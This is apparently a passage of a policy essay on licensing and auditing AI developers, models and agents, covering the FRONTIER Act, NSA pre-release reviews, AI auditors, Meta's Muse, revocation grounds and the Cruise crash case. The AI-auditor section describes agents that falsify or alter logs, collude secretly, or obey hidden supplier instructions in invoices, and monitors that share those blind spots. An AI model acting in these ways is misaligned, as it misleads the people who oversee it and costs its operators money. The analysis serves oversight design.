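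The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would license auditors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide which private bodies may act as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to retain one. This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, over the previous three years, has together with its affiliates taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Probably only a handful of companies qualify.

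Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the same period would need an annual audit to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor would not need a licence. The catering company would need neither kind of audit, since it has never trained a model.

An IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The standard is poor by Zhao's test for auditable claims because it gives no rule for weighing a benefit such as a cancer drug against a risk such as a cyberattack. To address this, the bill makes each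 IVO applicant submit its planned benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate before granting a licence. That fixes the criteria in advance, but plans could differ between IVOs, and a developer could choose the IVO with the easiest tests.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, says IVOs would have access to unredacted materials and records "at any time", but the bill requires "timely access upon request" to whatever is reasonably necessary, including staff and systems. A developer could argue that taking ten days to produce a log was timely. It could also impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits in its report. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1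 million a day.

The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the version officials read, as it might if it had invited the auditor itself. The developer could redact the public version, but officials could challenge redactions they considered too broad.

If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start only when the IVO makes that determination, an IVO that feared losing its client could delay the determination by continuing to investigate.

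Most of the rules on conflicts of interest have not been written yet. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue them. They must cover where an IVO's money comes from and how it checks the independence of its own staff and leaders. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry. For the simpler annual audits, the bill itself forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the result.

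In both cases the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. An IVO with only two clients, both AI companies, might own no AI shares and still be unable to afford to lose either client. Gujarat's plants had much the same arrangement before the experiment. The FRONTIER Act may offer an equivalent of the repeat readings, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. These assessments would work best if a different IVO did them and the Under Secretary chose some of the cases at random, but the bill requires neither.

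### When a verifier would lose its licence

The Act would require the Under Secretary to make rules under which an IVO must lose its licence on any of at least six findings. Four concern the IVO's own conduct: its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate, it departed from the plan so far that it could not do its job properly, a change compromised its independence from the industry, or it broke its other duties under the Act. The IVO would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation.

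The IVO has a defence to the last of these. It can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the deficiency and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer refused to carry it out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage IVOs to list many minor warnings, mainly to protect themselves, although a warning would count only if it identified the right problem and remedy.

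Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model of verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and revoking their licences when their work fails in practice. The threat of revocation is real but may come late, because catastrophes are rare and a careless IVO could verify weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. By contrast, the repeat readings in Gujarat exposed false reports within weeks.

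An IVO would also have little to lose except its licence. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But a negligent IVO would owe the victims nothing, which is hard to justify when it is paid to assess models carefully.

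The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead author, hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

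Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that Trahan had still not released the full text ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

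### Government reviewers and the bottleneck

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the most important reviews itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. The American AI Security Act, which he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

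The argument about clearances is convincing for weapons tests, because a tester may need classified information to judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon. It is less convincing for other parts of an audit. An auditor does not need a clearance to find out whether an agent falsifies its log, and the NSA has no particular expertise in detecting overpaid invoices. The agency also collects foreign intelligence, partly by hacking, so it has its own interest in what a model can do.

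Gottheimer's bill would also let a developer release its model if the government missed the 60-day deadline. That would prevent an understaffed agency from stopping the whole industry, but the models hardest to assess in that time could be released without a finished review.

Private assessors can become a bottleneck too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to retain an IVO begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If no applicant qualifies, no developer has to be assessed. If only two qualify, developers will have to wait for them, and the Under Secretary will be reluctant to revoke either licence because that IVO's clients would have no other available. The "mandatory" revocation could then depend on an official's willingness to make the necessary finding. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work and requires Congress's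 Government Accountability Office to report every year on their number, capacity and independence, including barriers to new entrants.

Licensing more assessors would shorten the queue, but it would improve the audits only if someone other than the audited company chose among them. Fathom's case rests on competition among assessors, but in Gujarat, fierce competition among auditors pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

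Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. This would cover more companies than the IVO rules, since it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. That funding could become the central pool that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Its managers could rate evaluators by how well their findings held up in repeat tests, and assign difficult cases to the highest-rated ones. Evaluators would still compete for work to some extent, but by being accurate rather than lenient.

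### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor could check the caterer's records every night for a few pounds, which no accountant would do. Its independence would depend on more than who pays for it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how far its technology overlaps with the agent's, and who could have altered the evidence without being noticed. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

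| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could still alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its own operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The operator, the host or the model's provider |
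| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before it is locked |
| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and ordinary programs repeat the key checks | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore scores 0 if it runs on the agent's own model and relies on the agent's own account. If a company will not disclose what its auditor runs on, the middle grade cannot exceed 1. METR's investigation at OpenAI would score no more than 1 overall, because the transcripts came from systems that OpenAI controlled. METR's findings were still detailed and embarrassing for the company. A low grade shows only that a failure could have gone unnoticed.

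An auditor running on the same model as the agent it audits tends to miss the same faults. Suppose 1,000 invoices each contain a fault. The purchasing agent misses 100 of them, and any auditor running on the same model would also miss 100. Both miss the same 90 because a supplier has hidden an instruction in those invoices that the model always obeys. Each system's other 10 misses are random slips, which it makes on about 1.1% of the remaining 910 invoices.

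With k such auditors, the expected number of faults that both the agent and every auditor miss is 1,000 × [0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011ᵏ⁺¹]. One auditor on the agent's model reduces the missed faults only from 100 to about 90, even though it may catch 900 of 1,000 faults in a sales demonstration. Adding more of these auditors, even a hundred, makes almost no further difference because they all follow the hidden instructions. A single auditor on another model, which also misses 10% of faults but makes unrelated mistakes, would leave only 10.

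Ghanem and Al-Bander assume the 90% overlap in this example for an auditor from the same model family. They combine it with an assumed chance that an auditor reports what it finds: 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm paid by the company and 1 for an auditor appointed by a regulator. They calculate how often an audit would reveal four kinds of fault in a purchasing agent, given that the agent had missed them. An internal team using the agent's model family and the provider's logs would reveal 5.9% of hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, but would never reveal altered logs or secret cooperation between the agents. An outside firm using the same model family would reveal only 8.9% of duplicate invoices, while an internal team with different technology and secure records would reveal 60%.

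These numbers follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured them on real agents. They make the choice of technology look far more important than the choice of who pays the auditor, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that they exaggerate the difference. Plants there hired and paid outside firms to audit them, and those auditors falsely cleared 29% of all readings. Even if every reading had broken the limit, the auditors would have reported at most 71% of violations, well below the assumed 90%. Some of the mismatches may have come from emissions that changed between visits, but the lower rate still has more evidence behind it than the assumed one.

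Using models from several companies makes their errors only partly independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, n judges are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, so this result implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text rather than auditing, so the correlation may differ for audits.

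An ordinary program can avoid this problem for some checks. A few lines of code that total each supplier's daily payments would have flagged the three payments of £4,000 on 11 November, and no hidden instruction could have stopped them from doing so. But such a program finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sensible auditor would use it to check the rules that can be written down, and use an AI model from another company to search the rest of the records for anything unexpected.

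### A named person's signature

Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person to issue the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it, even if AI systems do most of the audit work. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's lead assessment partner would also have to sign a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing important, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations.

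When a person signs an audit, the court or regulator has someone to question. The signer can explain why the dairy payment was undecidable and, unlike an AI auditor, can lose a career for making up a finding to please a client. If an AI auditor runs on a rented model, the supplier may have replaced that model by the time anyone asks about the audit. A company can also rerun an AI auditor with slightly different instructions until it produces a clean report, but a person who has to sign the report can ask how many earlier ones there were and refuse to sign.

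The argument against requiring a human signature is that the signer often cannot check what the signature covers. Even METR's researchers relied on a model to read OpenAI's transcripts, and a manager who signs 40 AI-written audits a week knows far less about each one than they did about those transcripts. The signature may lead readers to trust the report more than they should, and if the report is wrong, the company can blame an employee who never had time to read it. Requiring a signature for every finding would also slow down nightly checks, where an immediate alert is more useful than a considered opinion days later. For simple arithmetic, involving a person has no benefit and risks typing errors.

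The objections are strongest when a person signs without repeating any checks. A person who repeats an important check adds independence, because they do not share the agent's model, tools or vulnerability to hidden instructions. The law could therefore require the signer to list which checks they repeated, which they left to software and which model that software used. It could exempt routine alerts and require a signature only for formal findings that could be used to fine a company or stop its agent.

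For the caterer's November audit, this would take perhaps an afternoon. Software would match the month's payments. The accountant would open the bank's record for 11 November, confirm with the IT contractor that the approval record was complete, and sign their name to those two checks. If a regulator had assigned the accountant and paid the fee, the caterer could dispute the finding but could not seek a more favourable one from another accountant.

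## What a licence would cover: the developer, the model, the operator or the agent

Suppose a regulator accepts the accountant's finding about 11 November and wants to stop the catering company's agent from paying suppliers. The regulator can revoke a licence only if somebody holds one, so the law has to specify what needs a licence. It could license the company that develops models, a single training run, a finished model, the business of operating agents, or one particular agent.

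| What the licence covers | What revocation would stop | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | New training by that company and, if the licence covers supply, access to all its models | Copies that other people have downloaded, and agents on competitors' models |
| A training run | A run still in progress | Every model the developer has already finished |
| A model | The developer's supply of that model, and the agents that depend on it | Downloaded copies, the developer's other models, and agents whose operators switch |
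| The business of operating agents | All of one operator's agents, whatever model they use | The same model and software at every other operator |
| A single agent | That agent | An identical agent that the operator starts the next morning |

Revoking the model's licence would stop the split orders, but it would also cut off all the developer's other customers, including those whose agents work properly. Revoking the agent's licence would achieve little, because the company could copy the instructions into a new agent. Revoking the operator's licence is the right remedy if the company's settings caused the fault. But if the developer's update caused it, that would punish the wrong company, and the developer's other customers would still have their orders split. A law that licensed only one of the five would therefore leave the regulator with the wrong remedy for some faults.

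### Two permissions for a driverless lorry

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 splits responsibility between two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for the self-driving technology. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee the journey when nobody on board could take over the driving, as Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* explains. One company may fill both roles.

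Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a lorry that returns to its depot in winter with a sensor covered in dirt. Nobody cleans it, and after leaving at 5am the lorry fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would probably ask the operator why the lorry left the depot in that state. If the sensor had been clean, they would look first at the self-driving entity. If the operator lost its licence, it could not run driverless journeys, but other fleets could still use the same type of lorry. If the government withdrew the authorisation for the technology, that type could no longer drive itself in any fleet.

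The same division would work for AI agents with some changes. A self-driving entity answers for a complete vehicle, including its sensors, but a model's developer may not know which tools the caterer has connected. A software company that assembles an agent and sells it ready-made is closer to a self-driving entity. The test for authorisation would also be harder to write. A vehicle has to be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. Driving is one task with a settled body of law, but the same agent might buy flour and screen job applicants.

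The Act's distinction between journeys with and without a "user in charge" is more useful. A user in charge is generally not responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when the system signals them to. The caterer's employee has a similar role for orders above £5,000, but nobody has that role for smaller orders. A law could require an operator's licence only where an agent takes consequential actions that no person is expected to approve. Some operators would then appoint an employee to approve every action without checking it, so the law would have to define approval carefully.

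Most of this system does not exist yet. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but many of its provisions were still not in force in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. On 7 July the government laid regulations that reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for authorised vehicles (Department for Transport, *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles*, 2026). In late September insurers and lawyers were still waiting for a consultation on the wider framework, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecast broader deployment from 2027. The Act therefore shows how to divide responsibility on paper, but experience of withdrawing such permissions has to come from elsewhere, mainly from American robotaxis.

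### Permission for an activity

British financial law licenses activities, and it applies whether a person or a program carries them out. Section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in Britain without authorisation or an exemption. A firm's permission lists the activities it may carry on, and the FCA can remove one of them or cancel the whole permission.

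The Legal 500 gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending. If it later begins to recommend loans or help with applications, that may amount to credit broking, and the company may need authorisation even if the model, the users and the app's name stay the same. The Paypers reports the FCA's warning that some agents may need authorisation at launch, while others may develop into products that do. If the FCA later removed credit broking from the company's permission, the assistant could still explain electricity bills. That makes the permission more precise than any of the five licences in the table.

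This precision limits the reach of the FCA's permissions, because an agent can do a lot of damage without carrying on a financial activity. The permissions would not apply if it deleted a customer's files or broke into another company's server. They don't cover every financial tool either. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October that tools giving general information, without an individual recommendation, are outside regulation altogether. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move, but that this was for society and Parliament to decide (The Legal 500 reports the hearing).

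The company also has to notice that it has crossed the boundary. That is easy when engineers add a button marked "apply for a loan". It is harder when a language model knows a user's income and debts, because the model can move from explaining loans to recommending one during a conversation, even though nobody has released a new feature. The FCA concedes that personalised context makes these questions complex.

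### When a new function needs a fresh assessment

Meta's Muse is a good test because much of what it may do depends on settings. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse works only with the services a user connects, and a user can let it read email without letting it send any. Every purchase needs the user's approval, but for other tasks users can let Muse act without asking each time and decide how long that permission lasts. A separate "security agent" checks Muse's actions against these permissions.

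The four British digital regulators expect companies to assess later changes to such products as well as the version they launch. The Legal 500 identifies three kinds of change that can alter the legal position even when a product's purpose stays the same: access to new data, the ability to take a new action, and less human oversight. Connecting Muse to bank balances would give it new data, and a business that reads customers' payment accounts for them generally needs at least to register with the FCA. Moving money out of those accounts would be a new action and could require authorisation for payment services.

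Letting Muse buy things without approval would be the most serious of these changes, although it might look the smallest to an engineer, because Muse would need no new data or tools and Meta might only have to change a setting. A user who relies on seeing each purchase first would lose the one check that works even when the model has misunderstood the request.

A change of model should be on the list too. A new model could make different choices within Muse's existing connections, actions and approvals, as may have happened with the caterer's agent after its developer's update. If the developer updates the model every week, a licence for one exact version would require 52 decisions a year, while a licence for the product's name would let the developer replace everything the regulator had examined.

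*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI's plan for an American licensing agency, proposes a compromise. The agency would automatically approve new applications that were substantially similar to existing licences and brought no significant increase in capability. That would work for most updates, but small changes add up. Suppose the regulator treats an update as similar if it raises the share of nights on which an agent splits orders by no more than half a percentage point. Over 52 updates, the share could rise from 1% to 27% without a review. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully assessed. In this example, a limit of two percentage points on the total increase would trigger a review within weeks.

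British regulators had little power to insist on any such test before Muse's launch. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said the FCA had offered to test Muse jointly with Meta in its own testing environment and Meta had declined, according to Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, a Swedish report drawing on Wired. Payne added that such tests usually take weeks or months to prepare and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before, so accepting would probably have delayed the launch. By leaving out the banking functions, Meta also avoided an application that the FCA could have refused.

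The regulators are now examining a product that people already use. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said after the launch that her agency had to look carefully at how Muse works in practice, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The FCA has promised to assess the services firms provide through agents, "including how they develop over time", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. If Meta applies for permission to connect Muse to banks, the FCA could make such assessments a condition of approval. It could require a test before Muse can do anything new with customers' money or drop an approval step.

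### Agents that are hard to license

A delivery firm might start 5,000 agents a day, each of which exists for ten minutes to rebook one parcel. Licensing each agent would make even less sense than registering it, since the firm would need about 1.8 million licences a year. The only practical choice here is to license the operator. But if one licence covered everything the firm did with agents, revoking it over one faulty type could shut down all of them, and a regulator might hesitate to act. The licence could instead list classes of agent, each with its own tools and spending limit, much as a financial permission lists activities.

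Revoking a developer's licence would not stop a private person from running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because the copy on their home computer would still work. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written in about 2024, American export controls generally do not cover published software either. The law could require the person to apply for an operator's licence, but enforcing this would mean finding out what people run at home, which is far too intrusive for an agent that sorts email and orders groceries.

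Financial law largely avoids this problem because it regulates activities that people carry on as a business. Someone who lets an agent manage their own savings needs no permission, but they would probably need it to have the agent manage their neighbours' savings for a fee. Limiting licences to business use seems right for agents too. It would not cover a person who uses an agent to hack a hospital, but hacking is already a crime, and a licence requirement is unlikely to stop someone willing to commit it.

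If nobody can trace an agent's operator, there is no licence to revoke and nobody to notify. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in finance discusses a distinct "Agent ID" that would let firms check who is acting, for whom and with what authority. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recognises that Britain does not define agent identity and raises the concern that private standards will not work with one another. If banks and shops refused agents without a valid identity, an untraceable agent would lose much of its ability to spend money. It could still send email, and it might pass itself off as a human customer.

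The regulator could instead look for the computer on which the agent runs. ControlAI would require large cloud providers to know their customers, which could help the regulator trace an agent to whoever rents the machine. This doesn't work if the agent runs on stolen or privately owned hardware. For the most capable models, these weaknesses are a reason to intervene earlier, while the developer still has the only copy.

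### Proposals to license frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues made an influential version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option.

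Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate where licences could apply. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A single licence could also cover all three stages. Smith would start licensing at the data centre because a competitor could steal a model from a badly secured one before the developer applied to release it.

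ControlAI's scheme also has three licences. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, reach the data-centre threshold. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, so the licence would cover facilities that could not realistically train such a model alone. Covering them makes some sense because a developer could divide a run among several sites, but many universities and small cloud companies would also need a licence.

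The third licence is the closest to a licence for agents. Anyone developing an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purposes and the sectors where it would be used. The caterer might need this licence if connecting a model to its stock records and bank counts as developing an application, though it could expect automatic approval. ControlAI's proposal would also create a board with the power to order the shutdown of dangerous models and applications, so the agency could stop a single application without shutting down the model it runs on.

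In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should not start with models. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Its strength came partly from computation it did while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Dozens of small models working together could also be dangerous, even if each was well below any threshold.

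They would instead regulate companies that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plan to in the current one. They compare AI with banking and medicine. A manufacturer can do little to make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Agents are much more like the bank's products, because their developers and operators keep changing them and their safety depends on monitoring.

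The paper proposes a way to decide which companies the law covers but leaves open what the law should require of them, so the same spending threshold could trigger a reporting duty or a licence. If a large developer had one licence for all its models, revoking it would cut off hospitals and banks that use the safe models as well as everyone using the dangerous one, and few officials would dare to do it. Spending is a good test of which companies should have duties, but the regulator also needs the power to stop a single model.

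In his essay for Anthropic's 2026 policy programme, Dario Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for regulating AI. Developers would have to submit models above a computing threshold to outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse a release. His November 2026 essay added a power to block risky training.

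If officials do nothing, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a power to block can go ahead. With an understaffed regulator, that difference could decide most cases. Amodei would also require safeguards against political favouritism and limit the power to the four risks, so officials could not use it against a model that merely makes agents overpay for wine.

Congress would have to legislate for any of these schemes. The memorandum on existing authorities examined American powers from the Defense Production Act to copyright law and concluded that they could not support comprehensive licensing.

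### The case against licensing

Critics argue that licensing protects established companies, because an application costs a small company proportionately more than a large one and because large companies will influence the standards. Smith, who favours licensing, accepts that sprawling rules could lock in the dominance of a few firms. The argument about cost is weak at the frontier, where a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a threshold of $1 billion would exempt every small start-up. It is much stronger for operators, since the caterer might spend more on an application than its agent saves in a year. The argument about influence is harder to answer. Leading developers will help to write the tests because they know most about testing models, and Amodei's safeguards against favouritism would restrain officials more than competitors.

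Another objection is that licensing would restrict speech and research, because publishing code or model weights is a form of expression and governments should hardly ever make people ask permission before they publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but US export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so the question remains open.

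Courts might well treat weights differently from source code, because people can read source code to learn a program's ideas but can hardly read billions of numbers that way. The objection is much weaker against licences for operators. An agent that pays an invoice moves money, and a bank needs permission to do that even though its instructions are also made of words and numbers.

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would exempt most university research projects. But ControlAI also wants to ban certain capabilities below its thresholds, including AI systems improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, this ban would cover a student who uses a coding assistant to improve a small classifier. It would also forbid much of what the leading developers do now, since AI writes most of their code.

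That ban also illustrates the complaint that licensing laws are vague. Acting without a required licence is unlawful, so a company needs to know in advance whether it must have one, and critics doubt that anyone can define AI clearly enough for that. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how hard it is to count training operations. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed runs, the computing used to produce artificial training data, and anything a model learns after release. If the law instead licensed models according to their dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Laws based on uses can cover too much. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

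Their own proposal is also partly vague. A billion dollars of spending can be measured, but the sample text applies to spending on models meant to reason at a level comparable to "typical human cognition", and lawyers could argue for years about what that means. However, every licensing law has disputed borderline cases, and financial regulators have dealt with theirs for decades. Vagueness does less harm where a company can get a quick, binding answer from the regulator beforehand. It does the most harm to small operators without lawyers, which is a good reason not to license agents in general.

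Some critics of licensing would accept registration instead. They argue that regulators mainly lack information, that a register supplies it cheaply, and that ordinary law can punish any harm. This argument is persuasive for most operators. A regulator that does not know who runs purchasing agents would gain more from a list of operators than from licence applications, and the ICO can already order an organisation to stop processing personal data unlawfully.

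Registration can also amount to licensing. British businesses that only read customers' payment accounts "register" with the FCA, but the FCA examines their applications and can cancel the registration, after which they have to stop. The important choice is therefore whether to examine applicants before they start. Doing so is worth the cost and delay when a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse, as when a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help to build a biological weapon, or a company lets an agent manage thousands of people's savings. If a caterer's agent orders too much wine, the caterer can usually return it, so it should be enough to enter that agent in a register without examining the caterer first.

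## Grounds that would justify revoking a licence

A company that needs a licence to run its agents must be able to find out in advance what would get the licence revoked. Some grounds concern fault, where the holder did something wrong, such as lying to the regulator. Others concern risk, where the holder's agents are too dangerous to keep running, even if nobody is to blame.

A regulator that alleges fault has to show what the licence holder did and often what it knew at the time. If it alleges risk, it has to show how likely the agents are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. An engineer may remove a risk quickly by correcting a line of code, and the regulator then has no reason to keep the agents switched off. If the holder lied, however, that correction is not enough, because the regulator still cannot trust what the holder tells it.

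### The list in American nuclear law

Section 186 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act (Title 42 of the U.S. Code) is a useful model because it is short and covers both fault and risk. It allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application, for failure to build or run a plant as the licence requires, and for a breach of the Act or the Commission's regulations. The Commission may also revoke a licence if it learns, from an inspection, a report or any other source, of conditions that "would warrant the Commission to refuse to grant a license" if the holder were applying for the first time.

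Leaving out an important fact can count as a false statement, even if nobody intended to deceive. A federal appeals court agreed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on this in 1978, in a case where the Virginia Electric and Power Company had not told the Commission about evidence of a geological fault at the site of its North Anna plant. If geologists had discovered the fault only after the plant opened, the company would have done nothing wrong, but the Commission could still have acted because it would never have licensed a plant there.

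Accidents are not a listed ground, so a plant that injures someone keeps its licence unless the accident reveals a false statement, a violation or a condition that would have barred the licence. Even when the Commission proves a ground, it doesn't have to revoke the licence. For stores of spent nuclear fuel, eCFR's *Modification, revocation, and suspension of license* lets it choose between changing the licence, suspending all or part of it, and revoking it. Before revoking any licence, the Commission must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply. It doesn't have to give that chance if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public safety requires otherwise.

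The Act does not list obstructing inspectors or losing control of a reactor as separate grounds, and has little need to, because the Commission has detailed regulations on both and breaking a regulation is a ground. A new regulator for AI agents would start with few regulations, so its statute should list obstruction and loss of control as grounds.

### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

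On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

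The DMV and Cruise disagree about what officials saw the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The firm concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its briefings, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of them from seeing it properly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings. Those who briefed officials did not mention it because they meant to let the "video speak for itself".

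On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, partly on the ground that the vehicles were not safe for the public. It inferred from a single crash that they "may lack the ability" to respond safely when they hit a pedestrian. One crash was stronger evidence against Cruise's fleet than it would be against a fleet of human drivers, because a fault in one vehicle's software was probably present in all of them.

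The other ground was fault, because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's rule did not mention intent, which made the case much easier to decide. Even if Quinn Emanuel is right about the internet connections, the officials left the call without learning a fact that more than 100 employees knew. If the DMV had needed to prove intent to deceive, it might have spent months investigating the call while the taxis kept running.

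Intent became important later, in a criminal case over Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report left out the dragging, although Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a second report on 11 October repeated the omission, and Cruise did not correct it until 3 November. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding of no proven intent to mislead concerned the spoken briefings.

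Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that it cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, but the commission's judge asked why it should not pay more. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information.

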